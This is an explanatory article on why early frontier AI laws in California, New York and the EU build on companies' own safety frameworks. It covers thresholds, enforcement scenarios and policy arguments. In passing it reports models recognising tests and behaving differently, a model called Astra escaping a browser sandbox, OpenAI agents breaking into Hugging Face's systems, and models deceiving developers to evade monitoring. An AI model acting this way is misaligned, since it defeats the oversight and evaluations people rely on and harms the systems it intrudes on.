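# Why the first frontier AI laws were built on companies' own safety frameworks

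## Company safety frameworks before there were laws

Frontier AI laws govern the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first ones, from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, all rely on safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from their own models. AI companies had begun writing these plans before any legislature required them. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills on frontier AI with the EU's rules and with earlier voluntary schemes. The most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

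### What a framework contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in the policy archive AGORA) defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Under that definition, older models stop qualifying as better ones appear, with no change to the text. Lawmakers wanted something easier to check, so they chose the number of computing operations used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations and the EU's is 10^25. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, the EU's AI Office may exempt a model above its threshold or add one below it.

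Computing power is only a proxy for danger. A large training run is likely to produce a capable model, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Often what matters is how much the model adds to what people can already do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses this comparison for one of the biology thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model meets the threshold if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook would not meet it.

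Testers use several methods, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They also hire "red teams", people who act as attackers and adapt their approach to the model they are testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations when making major decisions about releasing models.

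An evaluation measures what a model can do, but the chance of actual harm also depends on who gets access and what safeguards are in place. A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but one that fails may have it too. The testers may have had too little time or access, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently, which Bengio and colleagues report is happening more often. This is why the company policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* call for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities.

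In a safety framework, a company names a capability in advance (the threshold), tests its models for it, and commits to a precaution if a model reaches it. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version as a pair of measurable levels, one for risk and one for protection. Once a model reaches the risk level, the company must reach the matching protection level, and if it can't, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

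### One threshold at work

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have them during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

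For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, and with no human steering it, the model can find previously unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

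The precaution is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. So in April 2025 OpenAI had written down what would trigger a halt, but had not yet worked out what protection would be sufficient.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a model called Astra was Critical. California's law was in force by then, but the Critical threshold is older than the law. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

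OpenAI then did more testing, which it described on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. While taking this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

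As a precaution, OpenAI had already stopped some of its training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave two reasons for slowing down, the early evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back its largest training run until August 28 but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. After judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, OpenAI released the model on September 3, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers was to have access for advanced cybersecurity work.

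The threshold seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. The company delayed a flagship product and accepted other burdens, including monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It is harder to say whether OpenAI did what it had written down, because the wording leaves open whether a partial pause with tighter controls counts as a halt until a Critical standard existed.

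OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged the result. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI can also revise the framework, and on August 18, between the first warning about Astra and the release, it said it would. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to models nearing the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates back to 2023.

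### How the frameworks arose

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The most relevant here is to test AI systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers including biological and cyber risks. The companies did not say what they would do if a test went badly.

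Two months later Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filled that gap with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 19, 2023, the first company framework of this kind. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program is level 1. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are not yet practically useful to an attacker. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert red teams found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and noted that this went further than a promise to do the red-teaming. If its models'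 capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures, it would have to pause training stronger ones.

Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic used an analogy to explain why a company would restrict itself in this way. If each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous new power, such as the ability to accelerate to supersonic speeds, the manufacturer would have to keep checking for new powers and would need a plan for when it found one. Anthropic credited the idea for such a policy to ARC Evals, the group now called METR. It also hoped that rival companies would adopt similar policies and that policymakers would find "useful inspiration" in the document, so it had considered from the beginning that governments might borrow from a company's framework.

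Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies, as it explains in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

At the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the big American developers, as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. More companies joined later, and CSIS counts 20 signatories in all.

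Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would use it to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. Its strongest promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if no precaution could keep the risk below the threshold.

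The commitments were voluntary. The text sets no penalty for breaking them and assigns no outside body to decide whether a company has kept them. Its section on accountability mostly commits companies to keeping their other commitments and assigning staff and resources to them. Companies chose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They could withhold sensitive commercial information, and they could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

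Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with published frameworks by late 2025. A comparison by Bengio and colleagues shows that the contents vary a great deal. Meta wrote that it would not release a model in its "high" risk tier and would stop developing one in its "critical" tier. Nvidia requires a detailed assessment of any model with the highest risk score, along with approval from an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. All three frameworks fit the general idea of the Seoul commitments, but they would lead to quite different decisions about the same model.

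### Self-regulation, codified self-regulation and government rules

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI describes these company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The easiest way to see what changed when lawmakers adopted them is to compare how three kinds of regulation would have applied if OpenAI had released Astra with no extra safeguards.

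Under pure self-regulation, OpenAI would have broken little more than a promise by violating its safety framework. The company writes the framework, judges whether it has followed it, and rewrites it when it wants to. Critics, customers and employees can hurt the company if it breaks its promise, but no regulator enforces the framework.

Under codified self-regulation, the law requires a company to write, publish and follow its own rules, but leaves most of their content to the company. A release that breaks those rules could now be illegal. According to METR, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. But the statute sets no cybersecurity threshold, so if OpenAI had written a looser one, that threshold would apply.

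Which document a company has put forward as its legal framework also matters. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices match the new laws, and said some of its internal practices go beyond what those laws require. Anthropic (2026) was still calling its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" in February 2026, nearly two months after California's law took effect.

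A substantive standard is a legal rule in which a legislature or agency decides what companies must do, whatever their own frameworks contain. The rule might specify which capability is too dangerous to release without protection, how to test for it, and how strong the protection has to be. Anthropic compared its 2023 policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product, but governments write many of the standards in those industries.

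Actual laws mix these types. All four of the laws below include some duties that don't depend on what a company has promised, such as deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Codified self-regulation is a description of their core. METR and CSIS give these dates:

- **EU AI Act and its Code of Practice:** the EU enacted the Act in June 2024 and published the Code in 2025; companies have had to comply since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.
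- **California SB 53:** Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.
- **New York RAISE Act:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- **Illinois SB 315:** lawmakers approved it in 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, with its framework and audit requirements following on January 1, 2028.

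## How the first laws turn a company's framework into a legal duty

In the findings that open SB 53, California's lawmakers wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, but that some companies' reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. So they made the practice compulsory. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) provides the full enacted text, which puts most of the duties in a new chapter of the state's Business and Professions Code, sections 22757.10 to 22757.16.

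### Who has to comply

The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major modification, so a company can exceed the threshold by modifying a model that was originally below it.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a framework. Smaller ones must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A smaller developer that ignores these duties breaks the law but faces no fine under this chapter, because the section on penalties covers only large developers. Since the threshold is based on revenue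 rather than funding, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would count as small.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

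- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Lawmakers left out risks from information already public in a similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and falls in a company's share price. On a literal reading, the cyberattack clause also leaves out attacks in which a hacker directs a model through each step, because it covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

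### What a framework has to describe

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. In it, the company must describe how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
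3. applying precautions based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and precautions when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the precautions
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft and tampering
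8. identifying and responding to serious safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that it actually carries out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Companies that had signed the Seoul commitments would have recognized much of this list. The important word in the statute is "approaches". A company must explain how it sets its thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. It must also explain its precautions and describe its approach to outside testing, but the law sets no minimum strength for the precautions, and no clause directly orders the company to hire a tester.

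A competitor could therefore set a much looser biological threshold than OpenAI's, such as one reached only when a model can guide a novice through every step of building a weapon. The competitor would still seem to satisfy section 22757.12(a) if it clearly described its thresholds, tests and precautions.

Legislators understood this when they voted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, described the bill as "very light-touch". According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a company could comply by admitting that it doesn't do something. But the statute itself uses only "how", so a court might expect more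 than such an admission.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that supports SB 53, explains why the law leaves the content of frameworks open. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design the risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies check their claims. But the report also lists the level of detail in a framework among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

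### Following the framework and changing it

The words "comply with" have the most legal force in section 22757.12(a). A company that skips a test it promised has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

A company can change its promises, though. It has to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No agency has to approve the change, and nothing in the statute prevents a company from weakening its framework. The statute also doesn't list acceptable reasons, so under the text a company could write that it dropped a precaution because its competitors didn't have one, as long as this was true.

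Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Reports to the public and to the state

A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to fulfil the framework. It can put all this in the "system card" that many companies already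 publish with a model.

The report's contents therefore depend on the framework. A company whose framework requires one assessment has only one to summarise, so its report can be shorter than if the framework required six.

Some of the risk comes before release, when only the company's own staff and systems use a model. Under the statute, internal use is not deployment, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. A large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't compare what a company told the state with what it promised in its framework.

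The rules on incidents don't depend on a company's promises. Any frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
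- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

All of these except deception by a model require actual harm. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not by itself trigger a report. If a break-in by AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face, hurt nobody and caused losses well below $1 billion, the developer would have to report it only if the agents had also deceived the developer itself in the way the law describes. Companies may report other incidents, but the 15-day deadline doesn't cover them.

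From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

### False statements and fines

Section 22757.12(e) bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are implementing and following their frameworks.

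A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and it must meet both conditions. A statement by an executive who sincerely believed a model was safe, but had ignored the company's own test results, would probably fail the second.

Under section 22757.15, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. For a company that only just counts as large, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that skips the same test on three models has committed one violation or three.

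Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The chapter gives no one the power to block a release or order a company to run a test. Its duties add to a company's duties under other laws, so the Attorney General can still bring claims under older statutes.

### One biology test, three outcomes

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a new model without testing whether it can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Section 22757.11(c)(1)(A) lists such help as a source of catastrophic risk. The Attorney General's options for responding to the missing test depend mostly on what the company had already written in its safety framework.

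**(a) The company promised the test and skipped it.** This is the easiest case for the Attorney General, who can sue the company for failing to comply with its own framework without proving that the model was dangerous or that anyone got hurt. Section 22757.12(a) imposes the duty, and section 22757.15(a) sets the penalty of up to $1 million.

If the company's transparency report said it had run every test in its framework, the company also made a false statement about its compliance, which section 22757.12(e)(1)(B) bans. That could be a separate violation with its own penalty. The company might avoid liability for the statement under the good-faith exception if, for example, its testing team had wrongly reported that the work was complete and management had no reason to doubt it. But the exception only covers statements, so the company would still be liable for skipping the test.

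Enforcement also depends a lot on how the company worded its promise. "We will run this test before every release" is easy to enforce, but "We will run biological evaluations where appropriate" lets the company argue that it never promised any specific test for the model in question.

**(b) The company removed the promised test from its framework before release.** The Attorney General can't penalise the company merely for lowering its standard. Dropping a biological-weapons test is very likely a material modification, so section 22757.12(b)(2) requires the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If it misses the deadline or gives no justification, the Attorney General can seek a penalty under section 22757.15(a) for failure to publish a compliant document. If it gives a false reason, the Attorney General could argue that it misled the public about how it manages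 catastrophic risk, which section 22757.12(e)(1)(A) prohibits.

The timing favours the company, which could change its framework on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the change as late as March 31. Until then, the public version would still promise the test. The Attorney General might argue that this version was still binding on March 2, since the law requires a company to publish the framework it follows. The company could reply that a 30-day grace period only makes sense if changes can take effect before publication. The text doesn't clearly favour either side. The Attorney General would have a better argument if the old framework had required the test at an earlier stage, such as before extensive internal use, because the company would already have broken its promise when it made the change.

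**(c) The company never promised the test.** The Attorney General has no promise to enforce, but could still look at whether the framework covers the ten matters. Section 22757.12(a)(2) requires a company to describe how it assesses whether its models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which include helping with biological weapons. If the framework leaves out biology altogether, the Attorney General could argue that it isn't a "compliant document" and seek a penalty under section 22757.15(a).

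But a company could avoid this problem by writing, in a few sentences, that its staff judge biological risk by reviewing the training data or looking at scores on general science benchmarks. Experts might consider this a poor substitute for a proper test, but the law doesn't require the approach to be good. The Attorney General would then need a false statement to bring a case, such as an announcement that the company had thoroughly tested the model for biological risks.

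So the same untested model could lead to a fine, a publication duty or nothing, and the company that made the most specific promise is the most exposed. This gives companies some reason to promise less, or more vaguely. Publicity gives them a reason to promise more, because anyone can read a framework and notice that it has no biology test. How much that matters depends on whether customers, journalists and legislators care.

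A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of its legal framework. If it promises the biology test only in a voluntary policy and then skips the test, the Attorney General is probably in the same position as in case (c), unless the company also made misleading statements about the test.

### How the state would find out

In case (a), somebody has to discover that the company skipped the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 offers no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

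This criticism seems right about the text of SB 53. The "verify" half of "trust but verify" consists mostly of documents that companies write about themselves. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk, but the law doesn't provide for routine state inspections or tests.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also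 run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send the person who made the report monthly updates.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably cover an engineer who was supposed to run a biology test that the company skipped, but they would not cover a salesperson who only heard about it. The law leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees.

California's Attorney General can also investigate. In August 2026, Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on September 29 he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. The state can therefore demand information once it has a reason to investigate, but in this case the reason was an incident that had already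 happened.

In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the summary in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The summary doesn't mention SB 53, which would cover only part of the accusation. SB 53 bans certain misleading statements, but it has no general rule against developing a model without adequate safeguards. To win on that point, the state would need to rely on another law or on a promise in OpenAI's own framework.

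### New York's version

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act followed it closely only after it was amended. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as aligning the Act with California's law. The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed and replaced the original article and moved the start date from 90 days after the Act became law to January 1, 2027. Summaries of the original Act can therefore be wrong about what New York now requires.

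The amended Act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten matters and the same 30-day rule for changes. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten |
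| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
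| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the Act |

The words "in detail" could matter most in case (c). In California, a few vague sentences about biological risk might be enough, but New York's Attorney General could more easily argue that such a framework doesn't comply. Requiring detail would still only make the framework more informative, without strengthening a weak approach. Cases (a) and (b) would have much the same outcome in New York, except that a company with an earlier violation could pay up to $3 million for skipping the test.

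The shorter deadline for reporting incidents is a more definite change. In New York, the deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by waiting for its investigation to finish. But New York defines an incident the same way California does, so most events that cause no harm still don't count.

New York also created a dedicated regulator, an office within its Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its major owners and gives contact details. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing. The requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the Act doesn't make filing depend on whether the model is safe.

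The New York office's power to write rules may matter more. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can write rules that let companies follow equivalent federal standards for incident reports, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's office can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act. It can also consider new reporting and publication requirements, such as making companies send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. This would let New York require more disclosure without passing another law.

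In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares these two laws with Illinois's SB 315 and finds that all three share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois goes further by requiring annual outside audits, though *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards.

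New York's office probably cannot use its rulemaking power to decide how good a framework has to be, since the additions that the Act mentions all concern information. In May 2026, State senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amendments, proposed a separate bill, S. 10456, that would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026).

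## The case that companies know the technology best

Under SB 53, a company decides which of its models' capabilities are dangerous enough to need precautions. Defenders of this arrangement mostly argue that nobody else can make the decision well yet. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) worked out this argument in detail before any of the American laws passed, in *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on how specific the legal requirements for frontier developers should be.

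A principle sets a goal, such as making AI systems safe and secure, and leaves the company to work out how to reach it. A rule prescribes conduct, such as the protocol a company must follow when it tests for dangerous capabilities. Compared with principles, rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date more easily and encourage box-ticking.

### The premises

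Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, and they list the assumptions behind this advice:

1. Researchers understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
2. Many safety methods are young. Companies rely heavily on dangerous-capability evaluations, but the field has no settled best practice for them.
3. Developers are in the best position to invent better methods. They employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other research institutions, and can give their staff unrestricted access to the models.
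4. Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, because the market pushes them to spend too little on safety.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
6. Regulators can judge whether a company's practice is adequate more easily than they can prescribe one.
7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, since there are only a handful of them and they are rich.

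OpenAI's tests of Astra show why it matters that the methods are new. If a legislature had written a maximum ExploitBench score into law, the limit could not have distinguished a model that could attack new targets from one that remembered the answers from training. OpenAI could respond by building a new test, but the legislature would have had to amend the law.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that judging a practice is easier than prescribing one. Schuett and colleagues have in mind documents such as a safety case, in which a company makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An official who couldn't design a test for biological risk might still notice that the testers had only two days with the model, or that they tested a version that refused to answer. Officials who lack the knowledge even for that can ask independent experts.

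The premise about incentives makes this argument harder to use in defence of light regulation. Schuett and colleagues aren't sure whether the premise favours rules or principles. Firm rules look better if the public can't trust companies to interpret a principle honestly, but companies might also game firm rules. Either way, Schuett and colleagues think companies need close oversight. They want regulators to have powers to get information and correct bad practices, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside parties would test models and check whether companies follow their own policies. Governments would urgently build expertise, and regulation would probably move towards rules as best practices emerged. A few rules could come immediately, such as a list of the information developers must report about their models.

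SB 53 follows only part of this advice. Schuett and colleagues wanted a binding high-level principle, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level, and a regulator able to tell a company that it had fallen short. California's law has neither, so the state generally doesn't judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, even though, on this argument, regulators are well placed to do so.

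Schuett and colleagues also say they would prefer more rules if adequate safety measures existed and lawmakers could write them down, if universities or others could innovate as well as the companies, and if legal certainty were a key goal. American nuclear regulation could begin with concrete rules because the government had its own experts to develop them, and it became more principle-based later. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues didn't think their conditions for more rules held for frontier AI.

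### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024, the month he vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked for advice on AI policy from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025, about three months before SB 53 became law. The report took no position on any particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which draws on developers' expertise while making sure that outsiders can check their claims.

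They start from the "evidence dilemma", an idea from the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio leads. If a government acts early on thin evidence, its measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

Bommasani and colleagues respond by proposing policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. A state that doesn't know whether models help novices make biological weapons can require developers to publish their test results, without first deciding how strong the precautions should be. Developers had left much undisclosed. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about precautions.

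This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Evidence only helps if lawmakers act on it in time, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that the opportunity to act may not last. They use the early internet as an example. Researchers had long known about its security weaknesses when, in 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. Policymakers reacted to individual incidents but left the underlying design alone. The flaws became much harder to remove once the network had grown. Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that a government must see harm before it has evidence, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

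Their two main cases of companies with superior knowledge are tobacco and energy, and in both the companies misled the public. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also lobbied for a single line of warning on cigarette packets, while South Dakota was considering a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal regulation then overrode stronger state efforts. Much of the companies' internal evidence came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general that was estimated to cost the companies $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

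Energy companies had similarly good information about climate change. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, described a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, according to a study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given governments the evidence much earlier. They say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and note that many have published safety frameworks.

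These histories support the claim that companies know their products best, but they also show that this knowledge is a poor reason to trust the companies. Tobacco companies' knowledge allowed them to mislead people so effectively. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI developers alone can't even fully understand such a new and complex technology, especially its risks. Outside evaluation can draw on thousands of people from many backgrounds who don't depend on the developer for money. But at the time, many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research on their models, and more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such research.

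Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a free-market version of the argument. It defends SB 53 because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so it argues that a state should collect information and leave room for experiments. But it warns that the summaries of internal risk, which large developers must keep sending even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them. If the reports turn out to be useless, Reason Foundation thinks legislators may turn to heavier regulation.

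In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment restated the case with more than a year of new evidence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues point out that previously hypothetical risks had now been documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They still defend SB 53's division of labour, but they call the law a "first step" that should not be the last. They argue that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents, and that it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster than regulators are used to.

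Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on Carnegie's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues state that both finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved. The argument's main points were already in print in 2025, and the moves aren't evidence that it is wrong. They do show how small the pool of experts is. A state that wants to check companies' claims has to recruit from the same people as the companies, which is hard when the companies pay so much more.

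### Safety plans in the food industry

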